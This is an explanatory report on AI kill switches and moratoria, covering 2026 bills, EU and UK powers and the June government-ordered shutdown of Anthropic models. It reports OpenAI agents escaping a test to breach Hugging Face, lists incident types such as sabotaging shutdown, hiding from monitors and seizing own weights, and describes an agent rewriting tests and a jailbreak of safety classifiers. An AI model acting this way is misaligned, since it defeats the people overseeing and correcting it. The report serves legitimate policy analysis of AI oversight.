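# Emergency shutdown of advanced AI and a global moratorium on its development: triggers, evidence, technical limits and enforcement

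## What are an AI kill switch, a termination clause and a moratorium?

An AI kill switch is the technical means of stopping an AI system quickly, together with the authority to use it. A termination clause is a provision in a law, contract or treaty that requires or permits such a shutdown when stated conditions hold. A moratorium is a ban on a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed period or until stated conditions hold. All three entered legislation and diplomacy during 2026, after AI systems from several companies broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

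An AI kill switch is mostly unlike the red button people imagine. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to include both an emergency shutdown under human control and a permission setting that cuts a system off from the internet. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a set of procedures more than a device. Powerful systems run across many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

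### Three acts under one name

People use "kill switch" for at least three acts: an operator stopping its own system, an authority ordering a system stopped, and states stopping AI development altogether.

The simplest kind of shutdown is an operator's stop, in which the company running a model notices a problem and turns off the model, or the part causing the problem, without government involvement. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an automated monitor alerts staff when a system appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. A law can require companies to have this ability but leave its use to them, as Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana's AI Emergency Button Act would do for developers, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence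 risks* (2026). The operator may also be a business using another company's model, and such businesses often lack this ability. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

In an ordered shutdown, an authority decides and the company carries the decision out, willingly or not. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security this power. In June 2026, a government order took a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) offline for the first time. Unless the government can stop a model itself, an ordered shutdown differs from an operator's stop only in who decides, and it fails wherever the operator cannot carry it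 out. Some proposals would give governments that ability through chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI processors should run only with a valid authorisation, which the authorities could withhold.

A moratorium is an agreement among states that nobody will build AI systems beyond a set limit. It need not shut down any existing system, and it binds companies that have done nothing wrong and covers systems that do not exist yet. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would set the limit at a certain amount of computing power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and goes further: it would halt work towards superintelligence worldwide. Its drafters call many of their numerical thresholds guesses and allow that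 nations might prefer smaller steps first.

A shutdown is easily confused with a moratorium. ControlAI wants kill switches within companies, within governments and between governments. With the last of these, a leader who had evidence that a system of a certain size was catastrophically dangerous could warn the others, and everyone could shut down any system near that size. That would be an ordered shutdown on a world scale, and it would become a moratorium only if governments then forbade anyone to build up to that size again. The group also proposes drills in which all advanced AI services are turned off for five minutes every six months.

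### What each act reaches

The AI models this report covers are very large sets of learned numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Both take computing power, or compute, and for the largest models this means data centres, buildings that hold many thousands of those chips. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. An agent is a model with tools that let it write and run code, use websites or move money over many steps with little supervision. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough computers can run a private copy.

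| | Operator's stop | Ordered shutdown | Moratorium on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Yes, by the developer | If the law covers unreleased systems | Yes, its main object |
| Inference in a data centre | Yes | Yes, through the operator | Only if the ban extends to use |
| Agent at work | Yes, by cutting off the model or the agent's access rights | Yes, through the operator | Only if the ban extends to use |
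| Private copy of an open-weight model | Only by whoever runs the copy | Only once the authority has found the copy | No, though it covers more capable successors |

AI systems are harder to shut down on private devices than in data centres. The British industry group NEPIC thinks that disconnecting users from a data centre, or shutting the centre down, would work for nearly all current AI systems, because nearly all of them run in data centres. Shutting down a system on a local device requires remote access to send the command, and the owner must not have disabled the mechanism. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point is more pessimistic. She told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and company networks, and that all of it would have to be found before it could be shut down. Both views can be right, since the largest models need a data centre and small ones fit on a laptop.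 How much Wilson's concern matters depends on how capable the small models become.

A moratorium on training would not stop existing models from running, even if everyone obeyed it. A shutdown stops a model from running but leaves its weights in storage, so the company or a thief can use them to start it again. Training of the next model can also continue elsewhere.

### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

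The best-known early demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It appeared on 22 March and collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

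The open letter's request was narrower than much of the reaction suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than that, which rather weakens the case for choosing six months.

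Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. No laboratory stopped, so the question never arose in practice. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, had accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not include a kill switch, although Fortune ran the headline *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework,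 set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain what it would do if it reached them. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

So the companies voluntarily promised to hold back a model that failed their own test. The commitment can be read as covering a model already on sale, since they also agreed to "further develop and deploy" only while they judged the remaining risk acceptable. The text doesn't require them to be able to switch off a running system, and no outside body may order them to do so. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* welcoming the companies' commitment "to halt their models", which is a fair description of the extreme case. Sloan also pointed out in that article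 that the pledge had no legal weight and no defined thresholds. The states at Seoul promised even less, with 27 of them agreeing to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* that asked for much more. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the date. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. The organisers used "superintelligence" to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement sets no six-month limit and does not mention compute. Its own site lists 71,390 signatures, while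 the Future of Life Institute's page for the 2023 letter gives 134,015 for the same statement, probably a later count.

Even supporters of the call for a prohibition disagreed about how to describe it. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a demand for a global ban, as opposed to the temporary pause of 2023, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called it a "superintelligence moratorium". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's point is that developers could end the prohibition by solving the safety problem. But "moratorium" ordinarily means a ban that lasts until somebody meets its conditions, and engineers cannot satisfy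 the second condition, public consent.

In 2026 governments took up the argument. In April an interviewer on Fox Business asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he answered that "there should be". In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), used the remark to argue for off-switches in the chips themselves, saying that software safeguards alone could not contain far more capable systems. The June order followed. In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July.

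By mid-September, American legislators had a separate proposal for each act. Kennedy wanted operators to have a switch, and Lieu and Moran wanted an authority able to order its use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. Because that ban would be permanent and cover only one country, it is not quite a moratorium, and not a global one. Kennedy's bill was the mildest of the three, but it still did not pass quickly. He asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, which a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate might cover search engines or the software doctors use to check prescriptions.

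The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders, followed five days later. Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries backed it, but the United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The statement opens with alarm and calls for standards, verification and perhaps a new international institution, but it does not explicitly demand a slowdown. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

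Some people think this discussion is premature. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring. Giella reports his argument that AI systems do not yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown, and that the talk of kill switches shows how little some participants know about the technology. The July breach weakens his point about seizing computers, since OpenAI's agents got into computers they had not been given, though that is far from being impossible to shut down. Monitoring is hardly an alternative to a kill switch, because someone has to be able to act on what it finds.

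### The strictest termination clause

The most demanding termination clause would take effect only on irrefutable evidence of an imminent threat. No prominent bill or treaty draft seems to use that wording, so it is best treated as a limiting case. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, comes fairly close, though it doesn't require irrefutable proof. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by WLRN. The Yudkowsky and Soares draft treaty sets a still lower bar. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII* lets states take protective action on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to.

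Other texts do not require evidence that a system is about to hurt anyone. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a civil-society document from 2018, has a "termination obligation", under which an institution must terminate its system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories want an international agreement by the end of 2026, lists as one example, without endorsing it, a ban on developing systems that people could not terminate immediately after losing control. Such a ban would govern how systems are designed, so it avoids a problem with the 2018 obligation, which requires an institution to switch a system off when it may no longer be able to do so.

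There is a case for a strict clause, one that requires strong evidence before a shutdown, because businesses have built these models into their daily work. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro that a switch could do economic harm if someone "triggered [it] too aggressively or without clear standards". But evidence of a threat tends to become irrefutable only once the threat has arrived, so a clause that waits for certainty may never take effect while a shutdown would still help. The 2023 letter called for proof of safety instead, demanding safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Most of the disagreement about triggers falls between these two positions and concerns what has to happen, and how sure the decision-maker must be, before anyone stops anything.

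The strict clause also doesn't specify who would verify the evidence, even though the company under suspicion holds most of the records. It works only if the system stops when ordered to. It also binds only those covered by the law or treaty. Competitors elsewhere can continue, so stopping development itself would depend on whether a worldwide halt could hold.

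## Which shutdown duties and powers exist or have been proposed?

In December 2026 the European Union had a law allowing officials to pull a general-purpose AI model from the market. The United States and Britain had no statute written for that purpose, only proposals. The most detailed proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Large developers would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, could order them to use it. Officials could not shut systems down themselves and would have no access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency points out.

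### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered technology or a system that contains one. It must offer that technology to outsiders through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. And, with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

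The compute threshold is set in dollars, not operations, so the amount of computation needed to reach it rises as chips get cheaper. A developer could therefore train a more capable model each year without exceeding $100 million.

The revenue test has a worse problem, because "such technology" could mean either one particular model or a company's whole line of models. On the first reading, a new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would miss it in the months after release, when its makers know least about it. The second reading closes this gap. Developers who give their weights away probably fall outside the bill on either reading, since they may earn little from the model and a download isn't really a hosted service.

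The secretary could fix much of this. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, weighing the burden on small businesses, national security, the systems' capabilities and how developers release their weights. The secretary could use this broad discretion to bring in companies that Congress left out, but only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident.

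### What companies would have to be able to do

Covered companies would need the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend access for a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The bill obliges the secretary only to consider requiring a graduated framework of measures short of shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The secretary must also consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually mention the graduated measures, but MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* overstates the text by describing the framework as something the bill would establish. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rule is due within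 90 days of enactment, while CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

None of the four actions covers training. An emergency order "may include" any of them, so the list isn't exhaustive, and a secretary could try to order a halt to a training run. But the company would have had no duty to prepare for that, and it could argue that a half-trained system has not yet been "developed". The omission looks deliberate, because at an event on 8 October Lieu presented the bill as a targeted measure that would not dictate how companies build models or prevent them from doing so, according to MeriTalk. A different proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would address pausing training. It was also in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

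### The four covered incidents and the order

The secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
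- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, alters its own safety restrictions without authorisation, or gains access to its own weights.

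Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says it covers models that the government deems too dangerous. Neither description matches the bill's text, which gives the secretary no ground for an order against a model that has done nothing yet, even if everyone agrees it is dangerous. However, only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and rewrites the tests instead, has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend. On a literal reading, that is a loss-of-control scenario which the company must report.

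H.R. 9917 requires any action the Secretary of Homeland Security orders to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This safeguard is presumably meant to prevent a shutdown over some doctored tests, but it depends mostly on the secretary's judgement. The FRONTIER Act's trigger, "imminent catastrophic risk", covers future harm and sets a high threshold for its severity. H.R. 9917 instead requires an incident that has already occurred, but a system caught hiding from its monitors meets that trigger, possibly long before it hurts anyone.

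Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would check the confirmation through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. The secretary would report to Congress, with no deadline for doing so.

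A company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider. The order remains in force during the review, so the system stays off. This rule is defensible, because suspending the order automatically would defeat its purpose in a real emergency. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. But the order has no expiry date and the court has no deadline to rule, so a company shut down by mistake could stay shut for weeks unless the judges agreed to suspend the order while they considered the case.

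### What disobedience would cost

After notice and a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $178 million a day. If an order covered everything the company sold, it would lose about nine times as much revenue by obeying as it would pay in fines for refusing. For a company just over the bill's $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

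The secretary can also refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A company that defied the court would face much more serious consequences than fines of $20 million a day. An order would also usually affect only one model, not the company's whole business.

A clause on minor breaches does more damage, because under it a "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this protects a company whose kill switch fails during an emergency, as long as it repairs the switch in that time. The drafters probably had small faults in compliance systems in mind. Limiting the clause to the standing duties would solve the problem.

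### Would the July breach have met the trigger?

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, so the drafters wrote this version before the public knew that anyone had breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most accounts present the bill as a response to the breach by OpenAI's models. The breach may explain why the sponsors introduced the bill that week, but it cannot explain the wording, which fits the incident badly.

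The bill's exclusion for testing is the main obstacle to applying it to the breach. The breach began in an internal evaluation that, in OpenAI's words as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a secretary who wanted to act could have argued that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had reached another company's live servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, and OpenAI could fairly have argued that its evaluation qualified. Anadolu Agency likewise concluded that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law.

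One of the models involved was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text is slightly more ambiguous, because the third-party condition is in the definition of the company, not the technology. OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, and one could argue that everything else it runs above the $100 million threshold counts as "a covered technology of such covered entity". A court might accept either reading.

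Even without these two problems, the secretary would have needed one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the closest fit, but according to Anadolu Agency the models were pursuing a narrowly defined testing objective, which OpenAI had set. It is unclear from the definition whether breaking into another company on the way to an assigned goal counts as pursuing an unintended goal.

So the breach probably fell outside the bill, though a lawyer could have argued otherwise. The exclusion is sensible because a law that treated every alarming test result as an emergency would discourage companies from testing. Congress could still avoid this with a narrower exclusion that covers only conduct that stays inside the test environment. An order might have come too late anyway, because for five days after Hugging Face's disclosure the public record did not show which company should receive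 it.

### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a shutdown switch, which the company itself would control, A News reports. This avoids nearly all of the difficulties described above, because no official has to determine that an incident has occurred and no company needs an appeal. Kennedy says he is worried about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own design until people can no longer control it.

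His bill protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown order, but it leaves the decision to the company, which loses revenue by stopping. A company that notices the danger and wants to stop hardly needs a law requiring it to, though the law would ensure that it could.

When Senator Rand Paul objected on 16 September to passing Kennedy's bill by unanimous consent, he offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy declined, saying this would cause delay. The bill can still pass through committee and a vote, so the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* overstated the effect of the objection when it reported that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt. Kennedy was not hopeful about the ordinary route, however. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quoted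 him as saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

States can also use their purchasing power. MeriTalk reports that Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered new safeguards for the state's AI procurement on 23 September, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems.

### Britain: switching off the building

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs supported and ControlAI backed. It would let the secretary of state turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install the equipment for this and hold regular exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision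 in the High Court. After an incident, they could resume only once they had taken mitigating measures and set up monitoring.

Sobel's amendment avoids several of the gaps in H.R. 9917. The minister could act on a risk without waiting for an incident, whatever the developer's revenue and whether or not anyone has released the model. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would help if the government had reason to believe that somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain, a case that the American bill does not clearly cover. The amendment is also less targeted than the bill, because an order against a data centre would presumably cut off all of its many customers.

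The government had not endorsed the amendment when Computer Weekly reported on it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted them. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* described his amendment as a proposal and mentioned no vote. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that he welcomed the idea but thought it solved only half the problem, because Britain depends so heavily on foreign providers. He has a point, because a British minister can close only data centres in Britain, and an American model may serve British users from another country.

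### The European Union and California

The EU AI Act contains two separate shutdown provisions. The first, Article 14, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The provider must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement lets operators stop individual products and has little to do with frontier models as such. It was not yet binding in December 2026. EU lawmakers had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

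The EU AI Act's shutdown power is in Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3% is nearly $2 billion. Fines under the American bill, at the daily maximum, would take more than three months to reach that amount. Under the Act's timetable, the Article 101 fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

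Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For withdrawal or recall, which are harsher, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can accept binding commitments in place of further action. This procedure suits a dispute between a regulator and a company better than an emergency that unfolds in hours. Withdrawal and recall apply only to models already on the market, so these EU powers, too, do not cover unreleased models.

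California's legislature passed a bill containing a shutdown duty, SB 1047, in 2024, two years before Congress took one up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training, which included stopping the training itself and every copy and derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models. No official could order a shutdown directly. Developers had to specify in writing beforehand when they would carry one out, and the attorney general could sue over violations that caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

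H.R. 9917 therefore has the emergency order that SB 1047 lacked but leaves out training, which SB 1047 covered. Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 applies to both bills. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | What stops | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
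|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | Inference, user access, single accounts or the whole system | Petition within 48 hours, without a stay; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | In committee at last report (26 November) |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The company | The company's own judgement | The advanced model it sells | None needed | Not law; Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |
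| Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Secretary of state | Catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security (Commons version) | Data centres or AI systems in Britain | High Court (Commons version) | Proposals at last report |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | One high-risk system | None needed | Law, but not binding before December 2027 |
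| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | The model's availability on the EU market | EU courts | In force |
| SB 1047 (California) | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Training, and all copies the developer controls | None needed for the developer's own shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |

### The case against mandating a switch

Rand Paul's complaint is partly about procedure. He told reporters that something "so pervasive as AI throughout our economy" needs hearings and a debate about the regulatory structure, and he called it "crazy" to settle the rules for a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. His complaint is hard to dispute as an objection to unanimous consent, but it is a weaker reason to wait because Congress has already waited. According to Fox News, Chuck Schumer brought lawmakers and technology executives together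 three years earlier to sketch a plan, and no legislation on guardrails followed. The New York Sun reports that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but argued that his colleagues would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exclude most of the prescription software Paul worries about, since few makers of medical software earn $500 million from a model that cost $100 million to develop. But if the software runs on a covered model, an order to shut down the model would stop the software too. The bill directs the secretary to consider backup systems and disruption to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't guarantee that doctors could keep using the software.

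Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a longer list of objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The timing of events in July supports him. But this objection does not apply to the rest of the bill, because the duty to report incidents and preserve records would be useful even if every order came late.

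Thierer's second concern is that companies would do only what the legal standard requires, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is possible, and the 30-day clause on technical defects shows how low the baseline could be. But the standard would reduce safety only if companies were already competing to build better shutdown systems and would stop once a minimum existed. He offers no evidence of that.

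Thierer observes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Reason adds a comparison with commercial drones, a market that China came to dominate while American companies faced years of approvals and paperwork. The comparison is poor because drone makers needed permission before they could fly, whereas H.R. 9917 does not require approval before training or releasing a model. The bill's supporters share Thierer's worry about China. At the October event Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, rejected a moratorium because "China's not going to stop", but he also backed kill switches there. Moran's position is similar. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Keeping a switch is a small burden for a company that already runs its model on servers it controls,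 though a badly judged shutdown order could hurt the company against foreign rivals.

Thierer's most serious objection is that the power could be abused. He calls a mandated switch over any information or communications system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability" and a threat to free speech. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure in the network. The text of H.R. 9917 supports Thierer's objection more than he seems to have noticed. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of a violation of the terms of service. Once a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order such a suspension. The proportionality requirement and the court make misuse harder, but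 nobody outside the executive branch would review the order before it took effect.

The sponsors respond that someone must have the authority to order a shutdown. Lieu wants the federal government to have a "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, and the argument for a process is the stronger of the two. A government had a frontier model taken offline in June, before this bill existed, so officials might still order shutdowns if the bill were defeated. Under the bill, such orders would at least be subject to a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a way to challenge them in court. Congress could address much of the objection and still keep the power by removing the reference to terms of service and making every order expire after some days unless a judge extends it.

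### Prospects after the midterms

H.R. 9917 expires with the current Congress at the start of January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Lieu wants it passed in the last weeks of the session. If that fails, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

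In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring counts mandatory kill switches among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support, but warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump could veto a bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before release. A duty to keep a kill switch is not a licensing requirement, so the order does not obviously commit him to opposing it. Lieu thinks a narrow bill like this one has a better chance than a comprehensive AI law, which he doubts Congress will pass.

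## What happened when a government had a frontier model switched off?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone that evening and did not restore public access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The department had no shutdown statute to use, so it relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

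### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic had released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts.

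The government knew about the release and had helped test Fable's safeguards. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims that officials explicitly approved the launch. The officials changed their minds after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block.

Accounts differ on how officials in Washington learned of the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon first told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call on another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other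 companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denied that any call was the basis for the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he told a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The call could still have prompted the evaluation. The order came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so an evaluation of Amazon's findings must have been quick.

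The two sides also disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration issued the order only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Axios reported that the call setting this deadline took place at 1pm Eastern time. The letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10pm.

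The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* links the 90-minute deadline to the letter. That doesn't fit the timing well, because the deadline would then have passed before 7pm, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The deadline more likely came from the 1pm call and expired at 2:30pm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials three times that day, so the White House could truthfully say that the talks lasted for hours. Anthropic therefore had about four hours' warning that the government wanted the models switched off, but the written order gave it no further time to comply.

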